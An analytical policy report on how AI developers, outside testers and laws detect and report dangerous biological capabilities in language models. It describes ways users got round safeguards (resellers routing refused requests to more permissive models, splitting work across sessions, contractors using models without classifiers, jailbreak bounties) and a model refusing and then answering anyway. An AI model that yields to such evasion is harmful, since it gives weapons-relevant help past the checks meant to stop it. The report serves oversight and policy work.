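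The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

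OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5* system card that it had decided to treat gpt-5-thinking, one of the system's main models, as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices. Because OpenAI had already assumed the model had this ability, accurate answers to dangerous questions would be evidence of failed safeguards more than of an unanticipated capability.

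The lower rating is harder to reconcile with the answers that staff were finding. OpenAI may have had good grounds for it, such as new tests showing that the model helped novices less than the company had feared. But the accounts of the investigation don't explain the lower rating or identify which model produced the worst answers, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI corrected an overcautious assessment or discounted evidence against the new one.

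The expert review also measured accuracy rather than uplift, and some answers may have repeated what a user could find in a book. Pearl adds that the newspaper did not fully explain how OpenAI detected the queries, though it strongly implied that they came from ordinary users, not testers.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic published a fuller account of its findings in September 2026, as part of a threat report on operations it had disrupted since December 2025. To its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, along with the most sensitive scientific details. None of the biological cases involved its Fable or Mythos models.

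| Case | What the user was working on | Models | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research to make chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Claude, version not named; a reseller's platform sent refused requests to a competitor's model | Blocked all exchanges about the application |
| 2 | Research on how highly pathogenic avian influenza adapts to mammals | Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off the stronger models |
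| 3 | A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 | Let the work through because it focused on weakening the virus |
| 4 | An atlas of venom peptides and a system for optimising them, with drugs as the stated goal | Claude, version not named | Let most of the work through by design |
| 5 | Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Claude, version not named | Let most of the work through by design |

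The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier correctly blocked a request. Anthropic investigated further because the application appeared to come from civilians but placed the research at a military institute. It found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised their location and used a more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

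Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic. It also shared its findings with the affected AI laboratories and with government authorities. The operator returned within days. The research also continued, and Claude edited some of the resulting documents, which described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. Anthropic concluded that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

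In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project was at an early stage, though the researcher's group probably had physical samples of the virus. Anthropic judged that Claude had helped mainly with clerical work in data analysis and with developing and designing studies, and that a stronger model would have helped substantially more.

This case is also relevant to Anthropic's decision, in its February 2026 risk report, to leave Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 under lighter protections because it believed they could contribute little to catastrophic risk. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 on one of the long virology tasks, just below the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. Weeks of real use are consistent with the February judgement, but Anthropic made both that judgement and the estimate of uplift. An outside virologist's reading of the messages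 would be stronger evidence.

The account in the third case belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Opus 5 to draft an entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to raising the question of an unanticipated capability. But Anthropic does not report an expert assessment of the application, and even a well-written application would not show that the experiments would work.

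The fourth and fifth cases concerned toxins that cannot spread from person to person. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, but these researchers were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports. Anthropic banned the accounts in May for evading its regional restrictions, which it could enforce without proving what the research was for.

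Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

The company sees these cases as evidence that state-associated researchers are getting round its controls to do significant dual-use work, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the first case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

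Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the threat report before publication, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description assumes a purpose that Anthropic says it could not establish. The published details support the narrower conclusion that capable scientists wanted Claude's help enough to hide who and where they were, and that they got it on some sensitive projects.

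### What a developer cannot see

Some customers use services with zero data retention, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's answers. A classifier can still block a message as it arrives, but investigators cannot read the conversation afterwards. The platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide its customers' work. Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it did from the platform's developers, who also used Claude through other accounts. After the bans, the scientists continued to access Claude through partners that kept no data.

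Resellers cause a different problem, because many people may be using one account. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case sent tens of thousands of messages within days, and an investigator who took them for one person's work would see a project that did not exist. Banning the account cuts off all its customers at once, but each can find another reseller.

Users may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over 10 days, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model. If one of them had noticed unexpectedly expert help with dangerous biology, any report would probably have gone to Moonshot rather than to Anthropic, which develops Claude.

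People can also divide a project so that no single conversation looks dangerous. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group spread the work over many sessions to hide its purpose and gave different instances of Claude separate roles. People could divide a biological project the same way, with one session for the literature and another for data analysis. Investigators can reconstruct the project if they can link the accounts and still have the conversations.

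AI developers cannot assess a project as a whole when its pieces are at different companies. The chikungunya platform sent its most sensitive prompts to a competitor of Anthropic. Before deploying a change, the platform's developers ran a test that failed if any such prompt reached Claude. Anthropic's records would therefore contain the more innocent part of a project, while the competitor might see a few alarming questions without their context. Neither company could judge how much the models had helped overall without comparing records.

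Expert users are the hardest to assess, even with a complete record. People who state a violent purpose are easy to identify and, as Anthropic notes, are often not very sophisticated. But a trained scientist can ask for the same help in the ordinary language of vaccine or drug research, and may not know the true purpose of the work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

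The difficulty of judging a user's intent matters less for a capability finding, because a specialist can judge whether the model's answer was correct and original without knowing why the user wanted it. But if reviewers see only conversations that look suspicious, they will rarely see those of the legitimate experts who are best able to draw out a model's full ability.

Developers can also overlook parts of their own operations. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report of the year, mentions an eleven-month gap in classifier coverage that Anthropic had previously missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had no biological classifiers running on platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited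 a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview without classifiers that block biological answers. Anthropic learned of the flaw from an outside tip and closed it within a day.

### The cost of keeping conversations

A developer can investigate only the records it has kept. The experts could review the ChatGPT answers because OpenAI still had the conversations. Stored records also let investigators link accounts, check which version of a model gave an answer and look again when a new concern arises. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require information about users and their institutions, and the "rudimentary observability" that stored data provides.

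Anthropic's position has shifted within a year. It gave offline monitoring a low priority in February 2026, but by April it had completed an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. Its August risk report included a decision on data retention, which rud.is links to concern about cyberattacks. The biological cases in September then gave the company a second argument for the decision.

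Storing conversations can seriously harm people who have done nothing wrong. They ask chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and unpublished research, and a stored conversation can leak or reach people the user never meant to see it. In traffic that Chinese AI companies had passed to Claude, Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. The company also says that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that could help governments defend against biological threats. Governments may welcome that information, but the risk of disclosing it gives scientists a good reason to avoid any service that keeps their work.

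Reporting a user to the authorities is a still more serious step. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, some OpenAI employees wanted to alert the police about violent users more often than the usual 15 to 30 times a year, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. Such decisions would be harder in biology cases, because a police officer is even less likely than a company reviewer to recognise legitimate virology.

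One compromise is to keep only flagged conversations, for a fixed period, and to let a small number of trained staff read them. In the invented base-rate example, the company would then store about 100,000 harmless conversations instead of nearly 100 million. But staff could still read more than 10,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. Keeping only flagged conversations would also have lost most of the evidence in Anthropic's last three cases, where the classifiers let the work through.

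It would probably be better to base retention on how sensitive the capability is. People asking for help with everyday biology could keep strong privacy, while those who want the most advanced help could agree to longer storage as a condition of trusted access. This would leave unanticipated capabilities poorly covered, since a developer cannot place conditions on a skill it does not know the model has.

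### Testing a released model again

Developers can also find such skills without reading anyone's conversations, by testing a released model again with newer tools, more time and better prompts. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 did better on the RNA problem when it had more computing time, which shows how much the set-up can matter.

A re-test should start by repeating the original test on the version now in use. Suppose the developer in the invented case had measured a 40% success rate on short troubleshooting questions. If the current version still scores 40% on those questions but 80% when it receives full laboratory notes, the model has not changed, and the first test underestimated it. If the score on the original questions has also risen, an update may have improved the model, or the questions may have become public and entered its training data.

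To learn of dangerous capabilities from users, developers need to label model versions carefully. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2026, it left earlier versions of the same models running in its Codex and Work products. A finding from one product might therefore not recur in another that uses a model of the same name. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the versions by month of release.

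Anthropic's rules already include regular reassessment, and the company expects to publish a risk report on all its models every three to six months. These reviews can change earlier conclusions. After discovering the missing classifiers on its contractor platforms, the company revised its published estimate of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low, according to The Next Web. That correction concerned safeguards, but the same process could correct a mistaken judgement about capability.

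Outside reviewers can also contribute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on new measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 and on impressions of the model from its public use. That review covered AI research, but a panel of biologists could reassess a released model in the same way.

But a scheduled review may not involve much new testing. For the February risk report, Anthropic reused the result of a weapons-planning trial on the older Opus 4 instead of running the trial on Opus 4.6. People using Opus 4 had scored 63% on their plans, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. The company reserves these expensive trials for models that might qualify for lighter protections, and Opus 4.6 already had the stronger ones. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't show how much more the newer model could do.

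Scheduled reviews are also slow. The August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. A capability discovered just after the cut-off could wait months for the next report. Developers can shorten the delay by re-testing whenever they have a specific reason, such as a new research tool that works with the model, a surprising result from a similar model or a cluster of unusually good answers in the logs.

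In the invented case, the developer could have found the model's skill before the virologist did by re-testing the model. But the developer would have needed a reason to test troubleshooting again, and realistic problems with known answers that the model could not have seen in training, like the 30 in the virologist's notebooks.

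## How outside testers and insiders bring findings forward

A developer's investigators see only what passes through its own systems, and they mostly read conversations that already look suspicious. Someone else, such as a scientist using the model for work, a tester under contract or an employee on another team, may notice a dangerous capability first. How easily they can report it depends on their relationship with the company. A contracted tester has a contact at the company, but someone with no ties to it may have only a feedback button and may have broken the company's rules by running the test.

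### Who might notice first

Contracted red-teamers get the best access, sometimes including versions without trained refusals, but companies mostly hire them before a release. Academic biologists usually start using a model after its release, but they have the advantage of knowing things that cannot be in its training data, such as unpublished results in a virologist's notebooks.

Independent evaluators can put the same questions to several companies' models and learn whether only one of them has an ability. Some work for both developers and governments. The non-profit FAR.AI tests models for developers before release and for governments afterwards, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, another safety non-profit. Government institutes can also pay for slow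 and expensive work, as AISI did when it tested how much models helped with work in a real laboratory.

Ordinary users are by far the largest group, but few of them can tell expert advice from confident-sounding nonsense, so they are more likely to report an answer that sounds frightening than a correct one that doesn't. Employees see internal test results, complaints and the reasons for the company's decisions, but they may not be able to change those decisions. The Decoder reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating even though its staff kept finding problematic answers.

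### The April 2026 accounts

In April 2026 several scientists made their concerns public. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations they shared with the newspaper.

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested a chatbot for its developer before launch. In the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in public. Relman said it was answering "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The developer added some protections after his test, but he thought they were insufficient. He could not name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.

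Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He also probes leading chatbots, sometimes under an invented identity. In the conversations he shared, ChatGPT described spreading biological material from the air, Gemini ranked livestock diseases by the damage they could do, and Claude gave a recipe for a new toxin against rodents. Esvelt thought a biologist could adapt the toxin to people fairly easily. Another scientist, who stayed anonymous for fear of professional reprisals, asked a Google research tool for instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He received 8,000 words, which he considered partly wrong but still a significant help to someone with bad intentions.

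Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Google said its biologists had judged Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model to be harmless and based on public information. OpenAI said the airborne example would not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, saw "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act.

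The newspaper also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the ideas for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists, whose main difficulty may be turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, doubted that an amateur could assemble a virus but worried about experienced people using AI.

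These are opinions about individual conversations, and nobody reported comparing the answers with ordinary search results, so they are fairly weak evidence of uplift. Several examples also look more like failed safeguards than new capabilities. For instance, ChatGPT declined to model the airborne spread of biological material because the answer would be too easy to misuse, then modelled it anyway. Relman's account comes closest to a capability finding, since the model's planning surprised a specialist. But he was testing an unreleased version, and other specialists cannot repeat his test without knowing which model he used.

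Companies made some fixes after the scientists' tests. Google said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the one for virus instructions. Esvelt said Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular agricultural threat. When the newspaper's reporters asked about the same microbe, Claude refused but offered to continue with an earlier model, which gave them details. Sanderford said this was intentional because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. That policy is reasonable only if the company has assessed the older model correctly.

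In a June letter, the heads of leading AI companies urged Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders and keep records of them, according to Fortune (2026). Such a law would make it harder for someone with a chatbot's instructions to get the materials. It is unclear whether the April accounts influenced the letter.

At least one database recorded the scientists' accounts misleadingly. *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, an AI-generated entry in an OECD monitor, classes them as an incident instead of a hazard, partly because police had arrested someone who consulted AI while planning an attack. The newspaper had mentioned that arrest, but it was a separate case, in which a physician in India was accused of trying to extract a toxin. The scientists had reported dangerous answers that had not harmed anyone.

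### Reporting to a company

A scientist who wants to report a finding privately to the developer has few ways to do so. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with a model's answers from any vulnerability programmes they have, which cover conventional security problems such as access to other people's accounts. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports that companies differ widely in whether they acknowledge vulnerabilities specific to AI.

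Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Users can mark an answer as unsafe or report unlawful content, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no way to explain how they had obtained an answer and no guarantee of a response. SpaceXAI offers an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply and had no way of knowing whether anyone had read his report. One case is not enough to judge how the company treats reports in general.

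OpenAI and Anthropic pay for certain biological findings through bug bounties, a practice borrowed from software security. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants try to get past the classifiers on the company's most advanced model. Anthropic gives them free access to the model and a set of harmful biological questions. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are.

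OpenAI's programme is similar. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got a model to answer ten biological and chemical questions. A year later, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if accepted.

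These bounties would not help the virologist much. Both companies pay for defeating safeguards, and she used no jailbreak. They also choose the test questions, so the programmes focus on dangers the companies already have in mind. A participant might discover an ability nobody expected, but the bounty would pay only for the jailbreak. To cover cases like hers, a company would have to accept evidence that its safety report is wrong, even when every safeguard has worked as designed.

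Anthropic has a more open arrangement for cybersecurity. After releasing Claude Fable 5, it launched a programme through which researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can take part without an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. They attribute this openness to outside pressure, as the US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. Another, better reason may be that a company can often repair a software flaw before the details become public, whereas a dangerous biological protocol remains dangerous after the model stops providing it. That justifies keeping the protocol secret, but it doesn't necessarily justify concealing that someone found it.

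Someone who finds the same ability in several companies' models must usually contact each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found no common form or shared place to submit reports. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight involved some coordination with other organisations. Most asked for the model's name but not for other details developers need, such as the exact version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product.

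Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their tool can prepare one report for many recipients, but when it launched in July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

### What discourages people from reporting

A company's terms of service can make the test itself a violation. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warned that leading companies' terms prohibited independent safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, yet many researchers were still hesitant to test its models. A cautious university lawyer will go by the written terms even if the company often doesn't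 enforce them.

An account ban would be a serious loss for a scientist who uses the model every day. If the company suspended the virologist's account before she had saved her 30 conversations, she would also be unable to show that evidence to a colleague or repeat the test on the same version. Her questions about a harmless virus probably would not lead to a ban, but a follow-up test of whether the skill extends to dangerous viruses might.

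NDAs create a different problem, because people must accept them before they know what they will find. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need the company's permission to discuss a jailbreak with outsiders, even after the jailbreak has been fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications under the NDA. A participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may therefore be unable to warn the competitor.

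Companies have a good reason to require some secrecy, since publishing a working jailbreak before the developer can respond would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. But they would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner. The set period matters most for a capability finding, because a developer can train a classifier to block an ability without removing it from the model, and the two sides could then disagree indefinitely about whether the problem is fixed.

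To prove a finding, a researcher may have to store text that would help an attacker and then send it to someone, perhaps by ordinary email. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on material that may be illegal to possess. Their own tool gives such guidance only for child sexual abuse material, not for biology. Whether holding dangerous biological instructions could lead to prosecution depends on the country and the person's purpose, and a biologist working alone would struggle to find out.

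Even a successful report may achieve little. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, developers grade severity by unpublished rubrics and have an incentive to grade low because a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. FAR.AI has contacts at most of the major companies, but Gleave still finds that the companies dispute severity and set their own timetables. As an evaluator, Gleave has a professional interest in the outcome, and a company may sometimes be right to dispute a grade. Without a published rubric, however, an outside expert cannot judge whether the company is right.

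### Safe harbours for researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have such promises from many companies, established norms for disclosure, and some protection under US Justice Department policy. In 2024 *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed safe harbours for AI testing. It examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI.

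In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing and gives researchers legal protections. Adoption is voluntary, and a company can make promises only about its own conduct, not a prosecutor's. CyberScoop reported that HackerOne had asked the Justice Department to explain how the department's policy on good-faith security research applies to AI.

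A company can't easily tell from the outside whether someone is acting in good faith. Esvelt sometimes posed as a crime writer in his tests, and an attacker might do the same. If anyone could invoke the safe harbour after a classifier had flagged them, malicious users would have a ready excuse and investigations would be slower. This concern is plausible, since the scientists in Anthropic's threat report disguised their location and sent refused requests elsewhere.

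Companies may also worry about liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a record of known risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A developer that invites reports adds to that record. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but withdrew its support after a public backlash. This shows that liability matters to at least one company, but not that it has led anyone to ignore a report.

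Google's objection is more practical. It doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, noting that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Even a slow fix is no reason to refuse the information, particularly about a capability, because the developer can correct its safety report or restrict access in the meantime.

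A company could reasonably offer different protection for different kinds of tests. Anyone who reports something noticed in ordinary, permitted use should be safe from a ban without applying first. People who want to ask about dangerous pathogens could register and use a separate account, much as bounty participants already do, so the company would know who they were before a classifier flagged them. Registration would exclude some capable people, including those who need anonymity, but the two protections together would cover the virologist at both stages of her work.

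### Whistleblower protection in California

Employees face a greater risk than outsiders because they can lose their jobs. California's SB 53 gives some of them legal protection against retaliation. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it has additional rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI was known to have passed both, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI.

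| | Reporting a danger | Reporting a breach of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
| What they need reasonable cause to believe | That a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety | That the company has broken a law, including SB 53 |
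| Where the report may go | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | A government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |

"Reasonable cause to believe" is a fairly generous standard, because the employee does not have to be right. The difficulty is that the belief must concern a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The routes to such harm that the law covers include expert-level help with a biological weapon, but not the provision of publicly available information.

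Suppose the virologist emails the developer, and a biologist on its safety team repeats her test with the same result, but managers decide not to change the published safety report. To report a danger, the biologist would have to risk their job on a difficult argument connecting the model's skill in troubleshooting a harmless virus to a single incident with more than 50 casualties.

The other route, reporting a breach of SB 53, may be easier. The law forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If the company kept telling the public that the model's advice was unreliable after its own test had shown otherwise, an employee might have reasonable cause to report a breach. It is less clear whether leaving an old report online would count. An employee can also report a suspected failure to disclose critical safety incidents,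 which the law separately requires.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and their board every quarter, so a manager cannot quietly suppress a concern. Covered employees need only act in good faith to use the channel, but they must have reasonable cause for their concern to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore be unprotected if the company works out who sent it. That may not be difficult when few people can use the channel, and the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying.

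LawAI finds several other gaps in the law. "Covered employees" could mean a handful of safety specialists or most people whose work relates to security. Contractors generally have no protection, although companies use them for red-teaming, and outside evaluation firms have none either. The law would probably not cover someone in Relman's position. It also does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency, so an employee who did what the scientists did in April would be taking a considerable risk.

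The consequences of a report are also uncertain. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken the law. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but it is not one of the places where a covered employee can report such a danger. A company that retaliates faces a state fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a business with revenue above $500 million. The employee can also sue for damages and ask a court to stop the retaliation, and the threat of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

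### Open-weight models and biological design tools

With open-weight models and downloadable biological design tools, outsiders are almost the only people who can detect a new capability in use. The original developer can retest its own copy but may not know that an altered version exists.

There are too many models to test them all. The website Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Most are probably too small or too similar to others to deserve much attention, so testers would do better to concentrate on the most capable original models and on versions that someone has trained further on biological data.

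Testers may also lack a safety report to compare their results with. The Centre for Future Generations points out that one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. In July 2025 the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. Anthropic was already applying special protections to Opus 4 because of weapons risks. General benchmarks do not measure biological danger directly, but a result like this is a good reason to test the open model.

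Experiments have shown that abilities developers suppress or leave out of a model can return after release. Suppression is the weaker protection, because further training can weaken a model's refusals at little cost. The Centre for Future Generations cites a study in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own purposes. Standard tests often miss such changes, so a company could adapt a model for harmless work and publish it without realising that it now answers dangerous questions.

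Leaving the data out of training should be a stronger protection, but researchers partly reversed it by fine-tuning Evo 2 on human viruses. The exclusion still raised the amount of data and skill a person would need. Anyone reporting a result like this should say whether the ability was present in the original model or appeared only after further training. If it was present from the start, the developer misjudged the model, whereas if it appeared later, the developer may have described the original correctly but trusted the exclusion too much.

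Some people who alter models discuss their work on public forums. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, suggests that US intelligence agencies monitor open-source and dark-web forums for collaboration on harmful biological models, and share what they learn with other countries, including China. This could catch people who advertise what they have made, but it would miss those who work privately. Heavy surveillance might also discourage legitimate developers from openly discussing problems they find.

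Design tools are harder for outsiders to assess because their output is usually a sequence, not an explanation that a specialist can read and judge. Goldsmith writes that these tools do not yet seem able to generate or modify pathogens dangerous on a large scale. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, has used Evo to design a virus that kills harmful bacteria. He told The New York Times that the latest version can design proteins to fight cancer but could potentially also invent lethal toxins. Confirming such a prediction might require making the toxin, so even a well-founded concern may have to go unconfirmed.

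Outside researchers can sometimes find a problem without making anything dangerous. In a 2025 study in Science, a team used AI tools to produce thousands of altered sequences for hazardous agents and found that the software DNA companies use to screen orders failed to recognise them. The team also proposed an improvement to the screening that DNA companies could adopt without waiting for changes to the AI tools.

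## What current laws require developers to report

In most places, a developer's legal duty to tell a government about a dangerous capability depends on whether anyone has come to harm. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers to report serious incidents, but none of these laws would require a report of the virologist's finding. The European Union has a similar rule for incidents. Many developers have also agreed to correct the risk assessments they give the EU when new evidence undermines them, and this commitment probably covers her finding.

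To compare the laws, suppose the virologist emails the developer, and the company's biologists repeat her test and get the same result. The company is large, trained the model with enough computing power to fall under every law described below, and offers it wherever those laws apply. It has also signed the EU's code of practice. Nobody has misused the model or come to harm.

### California's SB 53

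California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", a term whose meaning depends on the law's definition of "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

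The virologist's finding is evidence that such a risk may exist. But a developer has to report incidents, not risks, and only four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
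- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Help with a biological weapon comes under the second of these, which begins with the word "harm" and so applies only after someone has been hurt. Deception is the only event on the list that a developer must report earlier, and the model the virologist tested has not deceived anyone. The developer therefore has no incident to report, however good the virologist's evidence is.

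It is less clear how much harm would require a report. Suppose someone used the model's help to release a pathogen and three people fell ill. A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk materialises only when casualties pass 50, because the definition concerns harm on that scale. A prosecutor could reply that the risk materialised when someone carried out an attack capable of killing thousands, even though it mostly failed. A cautious developer would report the attack, but one that preferred not to would have an arguable case.

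The word "foreseeable" in SB 53 causes another difficulty, because a developer that had written that its model lacked an ability might later claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. If a court accepted this, developers could excuse a failure to report by pointing to their own poor assessments. The argument looks weak, even though the law does not define the word. It specifically names help with biological weapons, and courts usually consider what a reasonable company would have foreseen, not just what this one did. Once the developer had read the virologist's email and confirmed her result, it could hardly call any later harm unforeseeable.

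SB 53 also excludes risks from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model. The exclusion probably applies if a chatbot repeats a published protocol. It is harder to apply when a model combines facts from 40 papers into one piece of advice, because each fact is public but the advice may not be available in a similar form. The exclusion would not cover diagnoses of the virologist's unpublished experiments.

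A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advises companies to set up internal procedures for escalating incidents in time to meet these deadlines.

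The 24-hour rule applies only to a critical safety incident, so in a biological case the harm must already have begun. It would fit an outbreak that was still spreading, but not an attack that someone was still planning. If investigators at the company discovered that a user was close to finishing a weapon, SB 53 would not require them to call the police. Any report would depend on company policy, such as OpenAI's practice of reporting imminent and credible risks, or on some other law.

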